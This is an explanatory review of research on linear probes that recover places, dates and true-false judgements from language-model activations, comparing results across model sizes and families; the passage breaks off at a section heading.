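# Linear probes for places and dates in larger language models: more structure or more memorised facts

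## What a linear probe measures and why size might matter

A linear probe is a linear regression that researchers train to predict a known fact from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. For example, a researcher feeds the names of thousands of towns into a model and records the activations at the end of each name. The researcher then trains a regression to predict each town's latitude and longitude from those activations. If the predictions are also close for towns outside the regression's training data, the activations carry information about location that a linear formula can extract.

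Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran this procedure on models of several sizes, for places and for dates such as the year a historical figure died. Larger models gave better scores. Researchers disagree about what the improvement means. A larger model might contain something closer to a real map, or it might only have stored the locations of more towns.

### What goes into the probe

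Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most names take several. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, counted a median of three per name with the tokenizer (the text-splitting software) of Pythia, a set of research models from the group EleutherAI. The model has a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector of numbers for each token. In these models, a step called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token of a name is therefore the first position where the vector can reflect the whole name, and Gurnee and Tegmark read the vector there.

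The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and its length is the model's width. Width stays the same from layer to layer, although *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) notes that one step inside each layer uses longer vectors, four times as long in the standard design. Parameter count is the number of learned weights in the whole model, written as 7B for seven billion. Width grows with parameter count, but much more slowly. In Meta's Llama-2, the 70B model has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model but only twice the width, 8,192 compared with 4,096.

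A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one group trained with nearly the same recipe. Llama-2 is one such family, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is another. Wu and Wei (2026) used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Families can differ in width even at the same size. For example, the 7B Qwen2.5 model has a width of 3,584, somewhat less than the 7B Llama-2.

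### The regression

Suppose a researcher has n town names and a model of width d. The activations go into a matrix A with one row per town and d columns. The true coordinates go into a matrix Y with the same n rows and two columns, latitude and longitude (for a date, one column is enough). The probe is a matrix of weights W, with d rows and two columns, and its prediction for a town with activation a is the product aW. Ridge regression, the usual method, picks the W that minimises

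‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error on the training towns and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number λ puts a price on large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, and therefore

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the raised −1 marks a matrix inverse. AᵀA measures how the d coordinates of the activations vary together, and AᵀY measures how each one varies with latitude and longitude.

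The penalty matters because a probe with thousands of weights per output can fit a lot of noise. Some combinations of coordinates barely change from town to town, and without the penalty the regression could give them enormous weights to fit chance patterns in the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark set its strength, λ, by cross-validation. They predict each training town from a fit to all the others and keep the value that predicts best. They train a separate probe for each layer and leave the language model unchanged.

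A small neural network would fit better than a linear formula, but a strong enough probe can compute the answer itself. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* illustrates this with OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. If its activations held only a compressed list of the moves so far, a powerful nonlinear probe could still learn to work out the board from that list, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had computed the board. A linear probe cannot do this, but it can still memorise its training items, so only its score on unseen items counts.

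### R² and proximity error

The example below uses four cities to show how the scoring works. Its numbers are invented except for the true latitudes, and it omits longitude to keep the arithmetic short.

| City | True latitude | Probe's prediction | Continent average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oslo | 60 | 55 | 54.5 |
| Paris | 49 | 42 | 54.5 |
| Cairo | 30 | 36 | 14.5 |
| Nairobi | −1 | 8 | 14.5 |

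R² is the share of the variation in the target that the probe predicts. The four cities have a mean latitude of 34.5 degrees, and their squared differences from it add up to 2,141. The probe's errors are 5, 7, 6 and 9 degrees, and their squares add up to 191. R² is therefore 1 − 191/2,141, or about 0.91. Perfect predictions would give 1. Answering 34.5 for every city would give 0, and doing worse than that would give a negative score.

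Proximity error, which Gurnee and Tegmark introduced for maps, is the fraction of other entities that the probe places closer to an entity's true location than it places the entity itself. Paris lies at 49 and the probe places it at 42, a miss of 7. The probe places Oslo at 55, which is 6 away from the true latitude of Paris. One of the three other cities is therefore closer, so the proximity error for Paris is 1/3. For the remaining cities it is 0, which makes the average about 0.08. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. The measure accounts for how densely entities are packed, which is useful because, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a 500 km miss matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

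### Why a larger model might score higher

The simplest explanation is that a larger model has stored more facts about more entities, which would raise R² directly. Suppose a model has stored the exact positions of a share k of the test towns, spread evenly over the world, and the probe predicts the mean position for the rest. All the squared error then comes from the towns the model is missing, and R² equals k. R² could therefore rise from 0.8 to 0.9 just by the model storing the positions of another tenth of the test towns.

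A larger model might instead hold its facts in better order, in a map-like arrangement where a single direction tracks north and south across all countries and within each one. A model without this order might have, for each country, one direction that signals "this place is in Peru" or "this place is in Norway", and nothing finer. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can turn such labels into a good latitude predictor by giving each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. The geometry is then in the probe, which got it from the coordinates in Y, while the model has only a list of memberships. Even coarser labels can score well, as the last column of the table shows. A probe that gives every city the average for its continent has an R² of 0.75, although it predicts the same latitude for Oslo and Paris.

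Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models form a mesh of reference points at several scales, and that larger models have more points and finer scales, such as neighbourhoods within cities. This blurs the distinction between structure and memorised facts a little, because a finer mesh is better organised but also contains more reference points that the model has stored.

The remaining possibility is that the measurement favours larger models. Their activation vectors are wider, which gives the probe more weights to fit with. Barenholtz notes that R² grows with the number of inputs, and so also compares models after compressing every activation to the same 300 numbers. Training text may also explain some of the difference between model families. Llama-2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of size with the effect of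 more training text. Within a family the text is nearly the same, so this problem mostly goes away.

A place's name can also contain cues to its location. About a quarter of the world places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not be applied directly to the state's name, but the word is still in the input and attention can carry it forward. A larger model may be better at this, and also at guessing a region from the spelling of a town's name when it has stored nothing about the town.

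### Telling the explanations apart

Results on rare entities, which seldom appear in training text, can help separate these explanations. If stored facts drive the improvement, it should be mostly on rare entities, since even a small model knows where Paris is, while only the large one knows where an obscure village is. Better order should raise the score for famous places too, because positions that the small model already holds become easier to read with one formula. There is no particular reason for extra width to favour rare names. Among rare names, better use of cues should mainly help those that contain one. However, the common test data include few very obscure entities. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, dropped world places whose Wikipedia article drew fewer than 5,000 views over three years.

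Held-out blocks test for order more directly. The researcher removes a whole country, continent or period from the probe's training data and scores the probe on that block alone. If a model has only separate country labels, the probe should fail at any model size, because nothing in its training data links the label for Peru to a latitude. If the model arranges places like a map, the direction for "north" carries over to the missing country, and error there should fall as models grow. Extra width only gives the probe more freedom to fit the countries it is trained on.

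Neither outcome is conclusive alone. The probe could put Peru roughly in the right place without the model having any map, by using labels that cross borders, such as "in South America" or "Spanish-speaking", or the look of Peruvian town names. It could also fail even if the model has a map, because the model's coordinates may not line up with human ones. For example, longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so Fiji and Samoa, which are neighbours in the Pacific, are at opposite ends of the scale that the probe has to reproduce.

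A less strict check keeps the ordinary random split and measures how well a probe places items relative to others in the same country or century. Barenholtz subtracts each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates the remainders. A probe that uses only country labels scores zero on this measure, however high its R².

A baseline measures how well places or dates can be predicted without the language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from simple inputs the floor, and judges a probe by how much of the distance between the floor and the best attainable score it covers. With a floor of 0.5 and a best score of 1, raising R² from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the share covered from 60% to 80%. The floor depends on the data, so it is the same for small and large models. Subtracting it therefore removes the effect of cues that the simple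 inputs catch, but not of subtler cues that only a large model can use.

Static word vectors are one demanding baseline. They give each word a single vector computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and they contain a good deal of geography because the names of towns in the same region appear near similar words. If larger models have only stored more facts, they should outperform these vectors, but a richer baseline with a vector for each identified town should close much of the gap. If larger models are better organised, their lead should show up inside countries and on held-out blocks. A lead that comes from width should shrink once both sides have vectors of equal length. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, asked for comparisons with older methods soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network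 to Learn a "World Model"?*, make a similar demand in their definition, under which a network has learned a world model only if no equally simple function could have read the same thing directly from the input.

### What a probe cannot show

Even a high score on every one of these tests would not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the model and the probe being trained separately. The language model learns to predict text, and then the probe learns to predict coordinates from the model's activations. The probe's training does not involve the model's own task, so the score measures a correlation between activations and places that may or may not affect the text the model produces. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this limit in their own probes and looked for evidence of use by other means. A low score does not prove the information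 is absent either, because it may be there in a form that a linear formula cannot recover.

Much of the public argument was about this point. Gurnee and Tegmark presented their findings as evidence that language models have basic ingredients of a "world model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *muddles about models* that correlating cities with what people write about them is no substitute for a map. He also described a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The probe places some North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, so Davis suggested asking the model how far one of them is from a city that the probe places correctly, to see whether the answer matches the misplaced position. Davis bet at very long odds that it would not.

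## Probe scores for places and dates in small and large models

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed several models for the coordinates of cities. These models were much smaller than the ones Gurnee and Tegmark studied two years later. The probes often found the right continent but missed the city by thousands of kilometres, and the researchers concluded that language models encode only limited geographic information. Even among these models, the large version of a model scored better than the small one.

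### City coordinates in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Liétard and colleagues used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the name's activations over the last four layers of the model. Their linear probe was a Lasso, which, unlike ridge regression, penalises the absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. They trained it on 80% of the cities and tested it on the other 20%. They also trained a small neural network on the same data.

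Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, learn by filling in hidden words, so they use the text on both sides of a name. OpenAI's GPT-2 reads left to right, like Pythia and Llama-2. BERT and RoBERTa each come in a base version with a width of 768 and a large version with twice as many layers and a width of 1,024. Liétard and colleagues compared these models with Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and true positions of a test city.

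| Model | Linear probe (km) | Neural-network probe (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| BERT, base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa, base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 3,876 |

Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 6,900 km (linear) and 8,000 km (neural network), and every model did much better than this chance baseline. The linear probe's error was 19% lower for BERT-large than for BERT-base, and 11% lower for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base.

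With the linear probe, BERT-Large was the only language model to beat Word2Vec, by 370 km. Word2Vec was clearly the best when the probe was a neural network. One reason may be that the training set had only about 2,800 cities, which is few for a network that takes in 768 or 1,024 numbers per city. Word2Vec's vectors also came from far more text, about 150 billion words of news by Liétard and colleagues' count, while BERT trained on about 3.3 billion words.

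A further analysis compared the activations of cities directly, without a probe, and showed no clear effect of size. It measured how closely the vectors for two cities point in the same direction, and whether cities in the same country were more alike by this measure than cities in different countries. The difference grew from 0.06 to 0.12 from the smaller to the larger version of BERT, but shrank from 0.03 to 0.01 for RoBERTa. However, this measure uses the whole vector, and a model could hold latitude along a single direction that hardly affects the overall similarity between cities. A probe can find such a direction, so the probe errors are better evidence about the effect of size.

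### Six datasets and nine models

Gurnee and Tegmark thought the 2021 study probably reached its conclusion because its models were small. The largest had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as the 70B Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets and used them to probe Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and Pythia at six sizes from 160M to 6.9B.

Three of the datasets contain places. The world dataset takes cities, lakes, buildings and similar entries from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The US dataset adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York City dataset comes from the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges and other sites, most of them obscure.

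The other three datasets contain dates. In the first, the probe predicts the year of death of historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the 350 most famous people from each decade, which limits the weight of recent centuries. In the second, the probe predicts the release date of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The input includes the creator ("Stephen King's It") because many titles are generic. In the third, the probe predicts the publication date of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

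A purely random split between training and test items would leak answers in some of these sets. For example, if one of a singer's songs is in the training set, a probe can date the others from the singer's name alone. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all works by one creator on the same side of the split, and did the same with New York buildings that belong to one complex, such as an airport.

R² rose through roughly the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. The table gives R² on test items for linear probes 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model. The last column shows how much smaller the unexplained share of variation (1 − R²) is for the 70B model than for the 7B model.

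| Dataset | Entities | 7B | 13B | 70B | Fall in 1 − R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

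### How large the gains are

For world places, the rise in R² from 0.881 to 0.911 looks tiny, partly because a model that starts at 0.881 can gain at most 0.119. The unexplained share of the variance falls from 0.119 to 0.089, or by about a quarter. For songs, films and books, it falls by almost half.

Because 1 − R² is a ratio of squared errors, the typical error shrinks by less than these percentages. For example, if the headlines were spread evenly over ten years, their dates would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 years. The probe's typical error would then be 2.9 × √(1 − R²), or about 1.9 years for the 7B model and 1.5 years for the 70B model.

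For New York City, by contrast, R² rose by 0.14, the second-largest gain in the table, but this removed only 18% of the variance left unexplained at 7B, because the 7B model's probe explained so little. Nearly all of the gain came between 13B and 70B. Gurnee and Tegmark took the 70B model's relative success here as a sign that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

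The percentages also measure progress towards a perfect score, which may be impossible because some headlines probably do not contain enough information for anyone to date them. If the best possible R² for headlines were 0.9, the 70B model would have closed 54% of the 7B model's gap instead of 42%. The baseline matters too, and Garg has measured how much of these scores the spelling of the names alone can produce.

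The gains from larger models vary by dataset. For world places, the unexplained share fell by 13% between 7B and 13B and by 14% between 13B and 70B, although the first step less than doubles model size and the second more than quintuples it. For songs, films and books, the falls were 8% and 41%. Three sizes per dataset are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

A higher score on dates also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stored more dates. One of the headlines is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". Anyone who remembers when social distancing began can place it in 2020 or soon after without having seen the article. A larger model may score higher because it is better at this kind of inference.

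### Neural-network probes and prompts

Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that linear probe scores rise with model size at least partly because larger models hold more facts, and not only because they store the same facts in a form that a linear probe can read. They trained neural networks with 256 hidden units on the same activations, and these barely improved on the linear probes. On all six datasets, the neural network's score on the 7B model was below the linear probe's score on the 70B model. The scores were 0.897 and 0.911 for world places, and 0.819 and 0.864 for US places.

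The 7B activations seem to lack some of the information, although the test is not decisive. For the 7B model on headlines, the neural network scored 0.467 and the linear probe scored 0.564, which suggests that the neural network overfitted its training items. A better nonlinear probe might recover more from the small model.

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text around the name. Adding a question before it, such as one asking for the place's latitude and longitude, or a hint that the place was in New York made little or no difference to R². They had reasoned that a left-to-right model should prepare each name for any question that might follow, which would explain why an explicit question adds so little. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² more than they expected. Writing the names in capitals lowered it less, probably because the model has more trouble recognising the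 name from its pieces.

For headlines, the probe score improved notably when the activation was read at an added full stop instead of at the last word. A suggested explanation is that the model gathers a summary of a sentence at its final full stop. A probe score therefore depends partly on where the researcher reads the activation, and small differences between papers with different prompts do not mean much.

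### Eleven model families on one dataset

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world-places test on many more models, most of them smaller than Llama-2. Six of the model families process text left to right (GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT), and five are encoders, which process it in both directions (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and the multilingual XLM-R). They gave each model the question "Where is X in the world?", took the activation at the last token of the name, and fitted a ridge probe. They reported the best layer, which was usually the last.

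R² rose with size in left-to-right models and encoders alike. Even the smallest models gave a world map with recognisable continents.

Models of the same size from different families could score very differently. Gurnee and Tegmark found the gap between Llama-2 and Pythia especially striking and suspected that Llama-2's much larger training text caused it. Llama-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B have almost the same number of parameters and the same width, 4,096, so the gap must come from something else, such as the training text.

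But the amount of text does not explain everything. Godey and colleagues found that BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, was as accurate as a Pythia model three times its size, although BERT trained on far less text. The kind of text may matter, because about three-quarters of BERT's text was English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the names in the world dataset. BERT therefore probably trained repeatedly on articles about most of these places. As an encoder, BERT can also use the words "in the world?" after the name, which a left-to-right model cannot use when it processes the name.

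The multilingual models did worse than comparable ones. XLM-R scored below the other encoders, and mGPT scored slightly below Pythia models of the same size. Godey and colleagues call this odd, because text in many languages should cover more of the world. But the names and the question were in English, and a model that spreads its parameters over many languages may store fewer facts under English names, an explanation they did not test.

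### Whether wider vectors explain the gain

Godey and colleagues checked whether the extra probe weights that come with wider activations explained the rise in scores. They joined each activation vector to a copy of itself, which doubles the width without adding knowledge. The scores got slightly worse for every model they tried, so they concluded that width alone did not explain the rise.

The check is weaker than it looks, and a short calculation shows why. Let A be the matrix of activations from the previous section. The probe on the doubled vectors has two blocks of weights, W₁ for the original and W₂ for the copy, and its prediction is

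AW₁ + AW₂ = A(W₁ + W₂)

Only the sum S = W₁ + W₂ affects the prediction. The ridge penalty, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), depends on how the regression divides S between the two blocks, and it is smallest when they are equal. (If a weight in S is 6, splitting it as 3 and 3 costs 9 + 9 = 18, while 5 and 1 costs 25 + 1 = 26.) With W₁ = W₂ = S/2 the penalty becomes λ(‖S‖²/4 + ‖S‖²/4), so the regression minimises

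‖Y − AS‖² + (λ/2)‖S‖²

A probe on vectors joined to copies of themselves is equivalent to the ordinary probe on the original vectors with λ cut in half. If the researcher tunes λ freely, the best value doubles and the predictions stay the same. The slightly worse scores suggest that λ was fixed, or nearly so, and that the doubling weakened the penalty. In either case, the result doesn't show whether width helps probes, because a copy adds no new directions. A wider model gives the probe thousands of additional numbers that differ from the ones it already has.

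A more useful approach is to give every model's probe the same small number of inputs. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most and ranks them. They trained the probe on only the top k directions, which left it with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than the full probe. As k increased, R² rose fairly slowly, while the rank correlation, which measures only whether the predicted order of places or dates is right, rose much faster.

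They concluded that the model represents space and time explicitly, because its dozen or so strongest directions already contain the information, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years. They noticed that the first few directions mainly separated types of entity, such as cities from lakes, which would explain why a handful was not enough. Finding the information in so few directions makes it less likely that the full probe assembles its map from thousands of faint signals. But the model could still be storing coarse labels rather than a map, because a direction for "in Europe" would also be among the strongest.

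Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used partial least squares, a regression that uses the target values to find directions in the activations that vary with them. Two to six directions gave 95% of the best R² for each property they tested, including birth year, death year, latitude and longitude, in models with activations thousands of numbers long. The method searches the whole activation vector for these directions, so there are more candidates in a wider model.

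Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they used the model's own answer to a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" as the probe's target, whether or not the answer was right. A model's mistakes therefore do not lower its score, as long as the probe can predict them. If larger models scored higher mainly because they have memorised more facts, their advantage should shrink here, and between the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models it was small and inconsistent. R² rose from 0.90 to 0.91 for birth years and from 0.82 to 0.84 for death years, but fell from 0.83 to 0.82 for latitude and from 0.83 to 0.79 for longitude. This is only suggestive, since 13B is a small step up from 7B and all the entities were popular. The differences between model families were larger. At 7B, R² for death years was 0.82 for Llama-2, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.61 for Falcon.

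Comparisons across families also suggest that width is not the main cause. BERT-Large, with a width of 1,024, was as accurate as Pythia-1B, with a width of 2,048. Within a family, the effect of width is hard to separate from that of parameter count. One exception is Pythia, whose 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different numbers of layers, so width could not explain any gain between them. Gurnee and Tegmark probed both models but did not analyse the pair.

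### Which places improve

Godey and colleagues also looked at where the errors shrink. They averaged the squared error by continent for several sizes of Pythia, and it fell on every continent as the models grew. The gap between continents did not close to any significant extent. They then calculated the Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. If xᵢ is the average error for country i and N is the number of countries, the coefficient is

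G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (N Σxᵢ)

where the sum on top counts each pair of countries once. It is 0 if every country has the same error and close to 1 if almost all the error is in one country. Larger models had higher coefficients, both by country and by continent. In other words, every continent improved and the errors became more unequal.

A larger model can have lower error in every country and still have a higher Gini coefficient, because the coefficient depends only on the relative sizes of the errors. Suppose that a small model has an average squared error of 100 in Germany and 300 in Bolivia (the numbers are invented). Then G = 200/(2 × 400) = 0.25. If a larger model reduces the errors to 40 and 200, the difference between them narrows from 200 to 160, but G rises to 160/(2 × 240), or about 0.33, because the error fell by 60% in Germany and by only a third in Bolivia.

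The training text is a plausible reason why errors are larger for some places than for others. Godey and colleagues counted how often each country's name appears in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, Pythia's training text, and found 15 million matches. They counted countries instead of the places themselves because many place names are ambiguous, such as Fully, a Swiss town whose name is also an English word. Places in countries with more mentions had smaller errors. The correlation was mild, and not statistically significant for the smallest model. Southern places had larger errors than northern ones, though this pattern weakened slowly as the models grew. A place's population made no difference.

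Gurnee and Tegmark's results contain a similar hint. They calculated the proximity error for world places separately for each country and then averaged over countries, to compare it with the error of probes that had never seen the country in training, which was much higher. For the ordinary probes, the average was 0.071 at 7B, 0.068 at 13B and 0.071 at 70B. So by this measure the average country did not improve at all, although R² over all places did. R² counts every place equally, and Gurnee and Tegmark note that their list, which comes from English Wikipedia, leans towards the English-speaking world. A larger model can therefore raise R² by getting better at a few countries with many entries. (The two measures also treat errors differently, so part of the contrast may come from that.)

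This pattern fits the view that larger models store more facts. The towns a larger model adds are presumably those mentioned often enough in its training text for it to learn but too rarely for a smaller model, and English text mentions many more such towns in Ohio than in Bolivia. A better-organised map should improve the scores for Bolivia as well. However, the probe may cause some of the imbalance. It minimises the total squared error over its training places, so regions with many of those places influence the fit most, and the extra weights in a probe on a larger model may improve the fit in the same regions.

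### Newer model families

All the models in these sweeps date from 2018 to 2023. No published comparison seems to report R² for places or dates at several sizes of Gemma, OLMo, Llama 3 or Qwen, though several papers come close.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, probed two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They used partial least squares with 1,000 training entities for each of eight attributes: a person's birth year, death year and the year they started working, and a place's latitude, longitude, area, elevation and population. They tested the probes on 402 people and 777 places. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true values, averaged over the eight attributes, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

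| Model | Name alone | Question about the attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.736 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.674 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.728 | 0.766 |

Probe scores rose with model size for Qwen but not for Llama 3.1. The training entities came from Heinzerling and Inui's set of popular people and places, and most of the test entities are probably well known too, because each needed a full set of recorded attributes. An 8B model may already have memorised the facts about nearly all of them, particularly since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, many times more than Llama-2. If the 70B model also had a better-ordered map, it should have scored higher on these familiar entities, and it did not. But this evidence is weak, because a rank correlation misses improvements in distance that leave the order unchanged, 1,000 training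 entities are few for vectors this wide, and the averages include elevation, which Heinzerling and Inui's probes predicted poorly.

Adding the question raised the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 in every model, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark found that a question made almost no difference. The likely reason is that Gurnee and Tegmark read the activation at the end of the name, while Takagi and colleagues read it at the end of the whole question, when the model is about to answer.

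They also found a problem that affects any probe for dates. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, a probe trained on the year a person started working predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. The two dates have a rank correlation of 0.98 in a larger sample from Wikidata, and birth and death years correlate at 0.96. A probe could therefore score well on death years because the model represents roughly when someone lived, even if the model has not stored the exact year.

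*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) compared two smaller models from the Llama 3 series on the birth years of celebrities. The probe reached a rank correlation of 0.84 on the 8B model and 0.03 on the 1B model. For the populations of cities and countries, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.62. However, the birth-year comparison included only people whose birth year the model had given correctly. The 1B model presumably got fewer right, which would leave its probe with a smaller and different set of people.

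Other recent work uses newer models but does not answer the question about size. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) finds directions for birth year, death year and latitude in an 8B Llama 3 model, after removing entities that the model could not answer questions about. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes on ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 1B to 72B. The probes predict the distance between two years stated in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall facts about people or events. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the smallest errors near the final layer, but it uses neural-network probes on models that had received further tuning, so its scores are not comparable with those of linear probes on untuned models.

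## A fitted scaling law for probes on factual statements

Many of the comparisons above involve only two or three sizes of a model, too few to show how the score changes in between. Wu and Wei had enough sizes to fit a formula. Their probes classify statements as true or false instead of predicting coordinates or years. They covered 20 base models (models without the further training that produces a chat assistant) from five families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four of Qwen3.5, four of Google's Gemma-4, three of Mistral's Ministral-3, and two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.

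### True and false versions of one fact

Wu and Wei took short facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about people, places and things, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". They paired this one with a false version that ends in "United States Marine Corps", which is the correct answer for someone else. The two versions differ only in the answer, and each answer is true of somebody, so the wording gives little indication of which version is true.

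The facts cover 37 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and record label, and no relation appears in both the training and the test statements. Learning which birthplaces sound plausible therefore doesn't help a probe in the test, where it needs a signal of truth that carries over to new kinds of fact. Wu and Wei also drew subjects from every level of fame, because a sample full of famous names would contain mostly facts that every model has seen.

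They trained two kinds of probe on between 32 and one million labelled statements. The single-layer probe is a linear classifier that uses the activation from one layer at the last token, much like the probes for places and dates. The all-layer probe applies a linear formula to every layer at every token and scores a statement by the highest smoothed value along the text. For the 7B Qwen2.5 model, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. Five more datasets, mostly about harmful requests, gave scaling laws of the same form.

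The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Probe error is 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

### Error and model size

With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Wu and Wei fitted a power law to the seven sizes:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the parameter count in billions, A is the predicted error at 1B, and α determines how fast the error falls. The fit gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the size therefore cuts the error by 14%, since 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86. Every model was within 0.012 of the curve.

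Using error instead of AUROC matters because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Under this law, going from 1B to 2B raises AUROC by about 0.02, and going from 36B to 72B raises it by about 0.01. Both steps remove 14% of the remaining error, but a plot of AUROC flattens, so size seems to stop helping. R² has the same ceiling, as the scores for world places showed. However, the proportional scale can make small gains look large. At 72B, a 14% cut in error is less than one additional correct ranking in a hundred.

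The same formula can roughly describe the place and date scores. If 1 − R² is treated as the error, its fall from the 7B to the 70B Llama-2 model gives α values from 0.09 (New York City) to 0.27 (songs, films and books). These rates are similar to those for true and false statements, although 1 − R² measures squared distance and 1 − AUROC measures ranking mistakes.

Wu and Wei also tested the law on models outside the fit. They fitted it to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error of the next size up. Across both probes and all six datasets, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

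### Differences between families

Every family followed a power law, but the exponents differed a lot. The table shows the fits for both probes with a million labels. "Per doubling" is the factor by which the error is multiplied when model size doubles, so a lower value means a larger benefit from size.

| Family | Sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | α, all-layer | Per doubling | α, single-layer | Per doubling |
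| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0.468 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 0.457 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.279 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 0.288 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 0.055 | 0.96 |

Doubling model size reduces the all-layer probe's error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of probe error across families. According to the fitted curves, a Qwen3.5 model with about 8B parameters has the same error as the 72B Qwen2.5 model.

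Some of the spread probably comes from the narrow range of sizes in some families. Wu and Wei checked this by refitting the law to runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. With only two neighbours, α for the all-layer probe ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it settled near 0.2 only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The all-layer exponents of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range that Qwen2.5 produces over such short spans, while those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are above it. Heinzerling and Inui's comparison of Llama-2 7B and 13B covers a span just as short.

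The amount of training also matters. Wu and Wei trained single-layer probes on intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B released by the Allen Institute. The error was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The model's parameter count and width stayed the same, so neither can explain this fall. More training text would let a model store more facts, but it could also improve how the model arranges them.

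### How many labels the probe gets

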